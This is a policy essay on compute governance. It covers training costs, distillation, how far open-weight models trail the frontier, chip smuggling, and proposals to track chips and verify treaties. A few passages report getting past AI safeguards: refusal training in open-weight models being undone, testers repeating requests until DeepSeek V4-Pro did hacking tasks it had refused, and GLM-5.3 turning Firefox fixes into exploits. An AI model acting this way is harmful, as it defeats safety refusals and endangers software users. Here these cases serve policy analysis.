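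Open projects now work at a similar scale. Marin plans a training run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on compute donated by Jensen Huang's foundation. That compute would cost about $5 million at the October 2026 transaction price. A developer that already knows how to use the compute can therefore spend a few million dollars to train a model from scratch at a scale that was close to the frontier two years earlier.

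### A fixed level of danger and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money.

The lag depends on how fast the leaders' compute grows. If neither gets more compute, a small developer with 10^24 FLOP per run stays behind a leader with 10^26 and the same methods by 2.6 years at the sixfold rate and 4.2 years at the threefold rate. If only the leader's compute grows, at the fivefold yearly rate of the largest runs until 2025, the small developer still matches the leader's 2026 model in mid-2029 at the sixfold rate. But by then the leader is using more than 6,000 times as much compute as the small developer, up from 100 times, and the lag keeps growing.

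Pilz and colleagues expect the leading developers to pull further ahead in practice, because those developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. The main exception is tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has had almost nothing to gain from further progress, and anyone can catch up.

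The access effect matters more when the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone design a pathogen. If a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP can give that help, a developer with 10^24 FLOP will probably be able to train one that can sometime between 2029 and the early 2030s. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that having better models would be a poor defence.

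A model's usefulness for hacking depends partly on how far it trails the best models. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful to an attacker if defenders have already used a stronger model to find and fix the same flaws. A small developer that is always three years behind might never gain an advantage over defenders who have access to the better models and install the fixes.

Since the largest spenders will usually reach a dangerous ability first, Pilz and colleagues argue that supervising them deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to prepare defences before the ability spreads, and to make the leading labs test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. At the rates above, the ability takes about two and a half to four years to reach a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP, and longer if many of the new methods need scale or stay secret.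 It can take far less time if the developer doesn't have to train from scratch.

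## Shortcuts through models that others have trained

According to Premise 5, developers can also take a shortcut by copying other developers' models. They can fine-tune an open-weight model or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). They can also leave a finished model unchanged and use more compute on each answer. These methods cost far less than training from scratch, but they all require a model that someone else has already paid to train.

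### Reasoning models for a few dollars

In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and three other institutions released s1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 at the October 2026 transaction price.

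DeepSeek made a similar model by training Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples. Most of these were worked answers from its own reasoning model, R1, which it had built from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates about 5,000 tokens per example, or 4 billion tokens in total, and one training pass through them would cost about $1,500.

| Model | Starting model and its training compute | Compute added | GPQA Diamond, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
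|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 47%, 60% | 27%, 57% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^20 FLOP per pass | 47%, 62% | 27%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 59%, 72% | 39%, 80% |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, and AIME is an American maths contest for school students. The "before" scores are for the ordinary chat version of each starting model. The estimates of added compute for s1 and R1 are based on an assumed 40% utilisation and are probably a little high.

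Alibaba used about 350,000 times as much compute to train Qwen2.5-32B as the s1 team used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples still more than doubled the model's AIME score, but that is far too few examples to teach a model mathematics. They mostly taught it to use what it had already learned, by writing out its steps and checking them.

The same training examples help a weaker starting model much less. DeepSeek's smaller models are good evidence for this, because the company trained them all on the same 800,000 examples. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on AIME and 62% on GPQA Diamond. The version with 1.5 billion scored 29% and 34%, according to Epoch AI, and guessing would get 25% on GPQA.

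TinyZero, a Berkeley project from the same month, supports the same conclusion. For under $30, its developers used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to solve number puzzles, and the model began to check and revise its own attempts. A model with 0.5 billion parameters given the same training only guessed. The money also bought only a narrow skill, since the larger model learned to solve number puzzles and little else.

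The quality of the teacher model matters too. The s1 team soon replaced Gemini's worked answers with R1's, and the GPQA score rose to 63.6% in Epoch AI's data. That is slightly better than DeepSeek's model of the same size, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. DeepSeek's model stayed well ahead on AIME, so a small dataset is enough for only some abilities.

### What DeepSeek-R1's price left out

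DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, based on about 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That figure excludes the earlier research and the training of V3.

The figure also leaves out what DeepSeek got from other companies without paying. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately. OpenAI had also already shown with o1, its first reasoning model, that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all and o1 about ten times as much, although it calls the figure for o1 a guess.

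Knowing that something is possible can save a follower a lot of research. Epoch AI heard informally that Anthropic had reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It also reports that a small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information and perhaps half the compute. Their model scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

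$294,000 is a reasonable estimate of what a team that knows how would spend to add reasoning to a model as good as V3. Many people misread the figure, which doesn't include the cost of developing the underlying model. It still matters to a regulator because a team could download V3 for free.

### More compute for each answer

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so writing ten times as many tokens before answering takes roughly ten times as much compute, and often gives a better answer. The s1 team used a crude method to make its model write more, adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop. The model then carried on and sometimes corrected itself, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% with no further training.

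Current models have a setting for how long they reason. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the company's index score for one open-weight Alibaba model at four settings:

| Setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Highest | 20 | 28.8 |

The score doubles when the model takes a little over twice as long, and more than half the gain comes from the lowest reasoning setting. That is a large improvement for a model whose weights have not changed, though it doesn't mean the model is twice as capable.

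Longer reasoning does not supply facts the model never learned. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B, an earlier model in the same family, matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on the overall index. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Small models have fewer parameters to store facts in, and Artificial Analysis concluded that reasoning effort alone cannot close that gap.

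The other limit is that the user pays for the extra compute with every question. One person with a hard problem can easily afford this, but a company with millions of users needs many chips. Training thresholds don't count any of this compute.

### How far open-weight models trail

How well these shortcuts work depends on the models people can start from. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each main open-weight release since 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

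Those lags are measured on the day of release, when they are shortest. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An average over time is therefore more informative, which Epoch AI estimated at four months for January to May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months in visual reasoning, measured by questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking, with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that on the short tasks the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released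 four months before it, and on the networks it matched those released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. None had active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

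Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to a test whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The newsletter Interconnects AI also says that the Artificial Analysis index is probably a bit unrepresentative of the frontier. It predicts that open models will stay close behind only in coding, where they have plenty of public material to learn from.

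These comparisons have a second bias in the same direction, because they all measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lag of four to ten months behind the best closed model on the market is a fair summary of the evidence, but the lag behind the best model in existence is longer by an unknown amount.

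The gap between closed labs and their followers opens and closes in cycles, as a closed lab finds something new and others work out how to reproduce it. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. By then OpenAI had moved on to o1. Anyone with a model's weights can work on improving it through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was shrinking because so much progress now comes from these methods, after a model's release.

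### What runs on one graphics card

The leading open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1,400 GB even when each weight is cut to four bits, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 graphics cards. A model has to be about a hundredth of that size to fit comfortably on one card.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. The results for 2026 are similar. By April, eight months after GPT-5's release, Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, though GPT-5 also had higher settings. In August, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that Qwen3.8 27B, a later small model from Alibaba, was one point behind GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model released only two months earlier.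 Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of its index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

The models that laptops can run have improved just as quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the top score on the index for a model that a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 in the two years to May 2026. The best closed models scored 57 in April 2026.

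These comparisons make small models look better than they are, for several reasons. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. An overall score can also hide specific gaps, such as the factual gap between Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at its original 16 bits per weight, so the owner of a 32 GB card has to compress it, which can make it worse.

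In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis, who runs a small software business, writes that the graphics card he bought for local models paid for itself within two or three months. But he still can't trust the model to work unsupervised, because it gets stuck in loops and makes things up, especially when he compresses it enough to fit a consumer card.

Home hardware also limits how much reasoning a model can do in a given time. At four bits per weight, an RTX 5090 can read all 27 billion parameters about 130 times a second, so it can generate at most about 130 tokens a second for one user. Qwen3.8 27B generated 128 million tokens to get its top score on the index. At that speed, one card working on one question at a time would take 11 days to generate that many.

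A lag of six to twelve months is therefore still a reasonable estimate for benchmarks. For work that depends on wide knowledge or on running unsupervised for hours, the lag is probably more than a year.

### Distillation close to the frontier

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab approach the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time.

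If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to five, it is equivalent to seven to eleven months of progress in training methods at the sixfold yearly rate, or a year to a year and a half at the threefold rate. Without distillation, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would catch up with a 2026 model between mid-2029 and early 2031. Distillation would bring that date forward.

The compute saving can be much larger for a single skill. Epoch AI estimates that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, it reduced the compute needed several-fold for science questions and more than a hundredfold for a mathematics test. This matters for safety because someone who wants help with one dangerous task doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

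But a student model rarely outperforms its teacher, and copying the teacher's outputs does not replace reinforcement learning, so a developer that copies them still has to run that stage itself.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI converts to perhaps 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kratsios, the White House official, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5.

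The dates make the strong version of that claim doubtful. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have pretrained such a large model on them in that time. Pretraining would have required a lot of Moonshot's own compute in any case.

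### Attempts to stop it

The leading American labs forbid customers from using the labs' model outputs to train competing models, and close the accounts of those they catch. Some also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is the most useful part to copy. A lab can go further and sell its strongest model only to selected customers, or keep it for internal use.

AI model providers, like chip providers, have trouble telling one kind of customer from another. Someone collecting worked answers to maths problems to train a model looks much like a company that sells homework help. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 billion tokens cost $100,000, or $100 per account if spread over 1,000 accounts. Large campaigns are easier to spot, and banning their accounts makes the next campaign slower and more expensive, but it does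 not recover answers that a rival has already collected.

Governments have done less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after the accusation against Moonshot. Sanctions might deter a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but the US government would first have to show that distillation took place. A model's style is weak evidence of that, because the internet is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, and a model can pick up their style from it without its developer copying them on purpose.

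### Who has an ability and who reaches it first

Fine-tuning, distillation and longer answers all let people use or extend an existing ability. None of them would have produced the first reasoning model or the first model at the level of Fable 5. Those required research and a large training run, and few organisations have enough chips for such a run. Controls on training can therefore still affect who reaches a new ability first, and when.

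Limiting compute has much less influence over who has the ability afterwards. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need roughly two and a half to four years to train its own equivalent of a 2026 frontier model. If open-weight releases keep up their recent pace, it could download one after four to ten months. Downloading matters far more than falling training costs, and it depends on a few companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon continuing to give their models away.

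That dependence gives regulators specific companies to target, because those companies need large clusters and have known addresses. But a rule would have to bind all five, since everyone could still use the models of any company that kept publishing, and most of the five are Chinese. American policy doesn't yet cover the publishing of open models even at home. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

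Critics of compute governance have a strong argument that limits on training cannot recall weights once they are public. AISI similarly notes that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model, but permanently loses those options if it releases the weights. Users can also often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times.

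Such a model can be dangerous even when it is several months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This was dangerous because Firefox's developers had published the fixes before users received them.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's article that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, also quoted there, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

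A shortage of chips does little to slow a model's spread once its weights are public. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it announced Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. One copy compressed to four bits per weight needs at least 18 H100s, while the American rule on rented chips applies only above about 760 H100s.

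## Whether a control that leaks still works

Developers can download strong models, rent chips where the law allows it and buy smuggled ones. Premise 6 is that leaks like these mean there is no control at all, but whether that follows depends on what the control is supposed to do.

### Four meanings of control

A government might want to prevent a training run, detect it, delay it or make it more expensive. This table gives a rough judgement of how far compute controls could achieve each aim against four kinds of developer.

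| | Prevent | Detect | Delay | Make dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Unnecessary at 10^26 FLOP, hopeless for fine-tuning | No | Only until someone publishes a similar model | Slightly |
| Small firm | Usually at 10^26 FLOP, rarely at 10^24 | Yes if it rents, doubtful if it owns chips | By years, unless it starts from a published model | A lot |
| Large company | Yes, where the law reaches it | Very likely | For as long as the law requires | Little, relative to its budget |
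| State | Only by agreement or force | Partly, through intelligence | Probably, if it needs foreign chips | A lot |

Controls don't need to stop hobbyists from training a frontier model, because a single RTX 5090 would take about 50,000 years to do 10^26 FLOP. Rules about large clusters don't affect fine-tuning at home.

A small firm is the hardest case to judge because how visible it is depends on the size of its training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes so much money and so many chips that the firm can hardly stay anonymous, but few people outside the company would have any reason to notice one of 10^24 FLOP.

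Large companies are much easier to control than states because they have offices, auditors, investors and thousands of employees. A state can order its own police and data centre operators to keep quiet. Other governments can restrict the chips it buys, but they can't make it obey.

Premise 6 assumes that prevention is the only kind of control. It also assumes that a control fails for all developers if it can't stop the hardest ones to stop, a determined small firm or a hostile state.

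### The case that control must fail

Milton Mueller attributes the progress of AI to computing devices, networks, data and software improving together. Governing AI, Mueller argues, would therefore require controlling how companies make and distribute chips, what cloud providers do, how data moves and who can publish software. No single state has authority over all of that, and rival states will not agree to create a body that does, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular loophole. Mueller also argues that even trying would restrict free expression, competition and the freedom to experiment. Some of the proposals would require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that might backfire on the people who wanted them.

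In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues more from incentives, since almost everyone in AI would benefit if training across scattered machines worked better. Large companies could combine sites when no single place has enough electricity, universities could pool the few hundred chips each owns, and Chinese developers could do more with the chips they have. Ball considers it a safe bet that research with so many backers will make progress. Some capable models had also begun to fall below compute thresholds because OpenAI's o1 models gained ability by reasoning for longer. Ball thought two of them would probably have fallen outside California's SB 1047, a bill written for the next generation of models.

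Ball's most serious objection is that trying to control AI development can leave policymakers with less control than they had before. He expects something like the "War on Drugs", in which they push much of that development "into the dark".

### Why partial control can still be worth having

Mueller is right that a frontier model needs devices, networks, data and software, but because it needs all of them, a government can stop a training run by controlling just one. Nuclear weapons also depend on published physics and ordinary engineering, but inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent, since one company makes most of them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence stresses that the proposals in the 2024 paper on compute by Sastry, Heim and colleagues concern high-end data-centre chips and would exempt small-scale AI work and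 all other computing.

This answer to Mueller gets weaker with time. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a regulator trying to contain that ability has to watch more machines, and smaller ones, each year. Eventually the regulator would be watching ordinary computers, as Mueller says.

Ball's warning about driving developers underground applies much better to bans than to requirements to report a training run and test the model. A company would gain little by hiding from those requirements, and would risk losing its customers and its access to large clusters. It would have a much stronger motive to hide if it were forbidden to train the model at all.

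Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could easily track chip purchases by the dozen or so companies that matter. They also expected that anyone linking small sites would have to lay a lot of cable, which would be easy to spot. That second argument is weaker now, because participants trained Covenant-72B over the internet without laying any cables.

Governments enforce laws in other fields even though they miss most violations. Authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud, and Epoch AI looked at these rates to guess what share of chip smuggling is detected. Even when the yearly detection rate is modest, the chance of being caught grows over time. A hidden project with a 25% chance of discovery each year has a 58% chance of being discovered within three years.

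Arms control does not require perfection either. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI agreements should meet the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under that standard, a seal on a store of uranium can be breakable, as long as an inspector can see that somebody broke it.

The comparison with tax has a weakness, because each tax evader costs the state only the unpaid tax, whereas a single successful training run can produce a model that anyone can copy. If one model could cause a catastrophe, catching three developers out of four isn't enough. Premise 6 is closest to the truth for dangers of that kind, and furthest from it for dangers that grow with the number of people who have the model or the number of chips they can run it on.

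### What smuggling did to the chip controls

American export controls are the best real test of a leaky control on compute. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

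Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two methods. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%.

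The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for that year is close, at 169,000, but it doesn't independently confirm the CNAS estimate, because Epoch borrowed much of its second method from CNAS.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The first is an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whose arrest federal prosecutors announced in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The second involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rented chips to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 went to China.

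The other cases are much smaller. Prosecutors in Florida say that a sham property company sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China, and that officers stopped two more shipments. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that several smuggling routes were still active, including some through universities and Southeast Asia.

If the aim was to keep China from having enough chips for a frontier run, the controls failed. The median estimate is about 20 times the 32,500 H100s that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs, although many buyers hold those chips.

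The controls look better as a limit on the number of chips China has. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. American policy didn't cause all of that shortage, since China restricted imports of one Nvidia chip in 2025 and Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. But it is hard to believe that they would have bought so few without the controls.

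Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server makers charge, and one dealer reportedly sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million. The delay caused by the controls is harder to measure. The best Chinese open-weight models have trailed closed American ones by a few months, but nobody knows how far behind, if at all, they would have been without the controls.

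### Following the chips

The simplest tool is a registry, which needs no new technology. Owners would have to report when they acquire, sell or scrap a chip, as car owners do in many countries. In Megaspeed's case, comparing the chips it imported with the chips at its sites was enough to reveal that 50,000 were unaccounted for. But unless somebody checks the reports, a registry depends on owners being honest.

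Location verification is one way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, while a chip in the same city as the server could answer in a few. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

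The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In November 2026, senators were considering adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

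An expiring licence would go further, because a chip would work only while its owner kept renewing the licence with an authority. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working, even if nobody knew where it was. One design in Ansari's survey puts up to 10,000 security blocks on each chip, and every block counts down an allowance of computing. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate supervising processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip.

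Neither design exists as a working product. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it does, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. If work started now, they would be common enough between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 may well take less than 10^24.

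A licensing authority would also have the power to switch off another country's AI industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Following sites, people and money

Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. Power companies already meter its electricity. These methods work well for a cluster that draws 40 megawatts but poorly for one that fits in an ordinary office building. Regulators also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, which a regulator would need to know before acting on an alarm.

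Inspectors can visit a suspicious site. Under a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear sites. Inspectors of AI sites would need a legal right of entry and some idea of where to go, but they would not need a new kind of chip.

Employees can also provide evidence of violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations. A hidden training run needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could claim a reward. Such rewards work less well against a state, which can imprison people who report it.

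Buying that many chips also leaves financial records. Investigators could look for companies that spend far more on hardware than their declared business needs.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that dispersed training could exceed existing compute thresholds, with hardware costing from $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP to $3.8 billion at 10^26. Many start-ups could afford the lower sum, but only states and very rich companies could afford the higher one, so at that scale the extra cost is itself a strong control.

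Rahman also rates six countermeasures. The second column of this table, on what each one still needs, draws on the evidence above.

| Countermeasure | What it still needs | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | A law, and suitable chips or software | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | A law covering training runs | High | Low | Very low |
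| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | A law | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | A law or treaty | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Better detection methods | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | A law that few voters would accept | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four. None of the six gets a high rating against a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tried any of these measures against a real hidden training run. Location checks also can't cover chips already in use unless their existing software allows it, so some chips will remain unchecked until their owners retire them.

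### A treaty with very low limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a much stricter system would require. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They consider even a 10% risk that it would cause human extinction unacceptable.

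| Training compute | Rule for new training runs | A model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring | Covenant-72B |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction | Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 |

People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so one unmonitored group of chips would need five years to reach the prohibited level. Each participant in Covenant-72B had the equivalent of about 20 H100s, which would have exceeded the limit.

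Monitoring only new chips wouldn't be enough, because owners could use the millions already in circulation. Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, inspections and intelligence work. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until somebody develops secure ways to check them remotely.

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues accept the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make any fixed limit on compute steadily less effective. They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency like the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They think governments could monitor the relevant researchers because there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

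Mueller's objection is strongest here. Scher and colleagues concede that without a research ban, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable. So a permanent limit on an ability requires controlling either ideas or almost all computing, which a limit that only has to last a few years does not.

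Scher and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their proposal. No government has the political will for it. Inspections might leak secrets, authoritarian governments might abuse the monitoring, and the world would give up some useful AI. Members might run covert projects, and countries outside the agreement might refuse openly. They propose responding to open refusal with export controls and sanctions, then with stronger action to disrupt the project if those fail. That addresses the Internet Governance Project's complaint that nobody could enforce a pause on a large state that refused, but only if the members are willing to risk a serious conflict.

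In November 2025, they also believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Anthropic's disclosure a year later makes that look more optimistic. Its figure of 10^26 FLOP is still 100 times the proposed limit, so the disclosure doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier model within the limit, but it does narrow the margin. In the discussion started by backslashN, another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers of a similar plan had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

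### Six ways to check compliance

An agreement between rivals is worth little if they can't check on each other. Baker and colleagues examine how states could do this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They say inspectors have to confirm that each declared use of chips is what the owner says it is, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

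| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, and states may distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
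| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers could reveal in detail what a chip did, but cheats could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress. The last three need little preparation. A big advantage of network taps and sensors over new chips is that states could add some versions to existing data centres.

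Several layers help because a cheat has to evade all of them. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%. Real layers are never fully independent. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence, for example, weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Chatham House uses the same logic to argue for combining several controls. It accepts the factual part of premise 6, that controls leak, but rejects the inference that they are useless.

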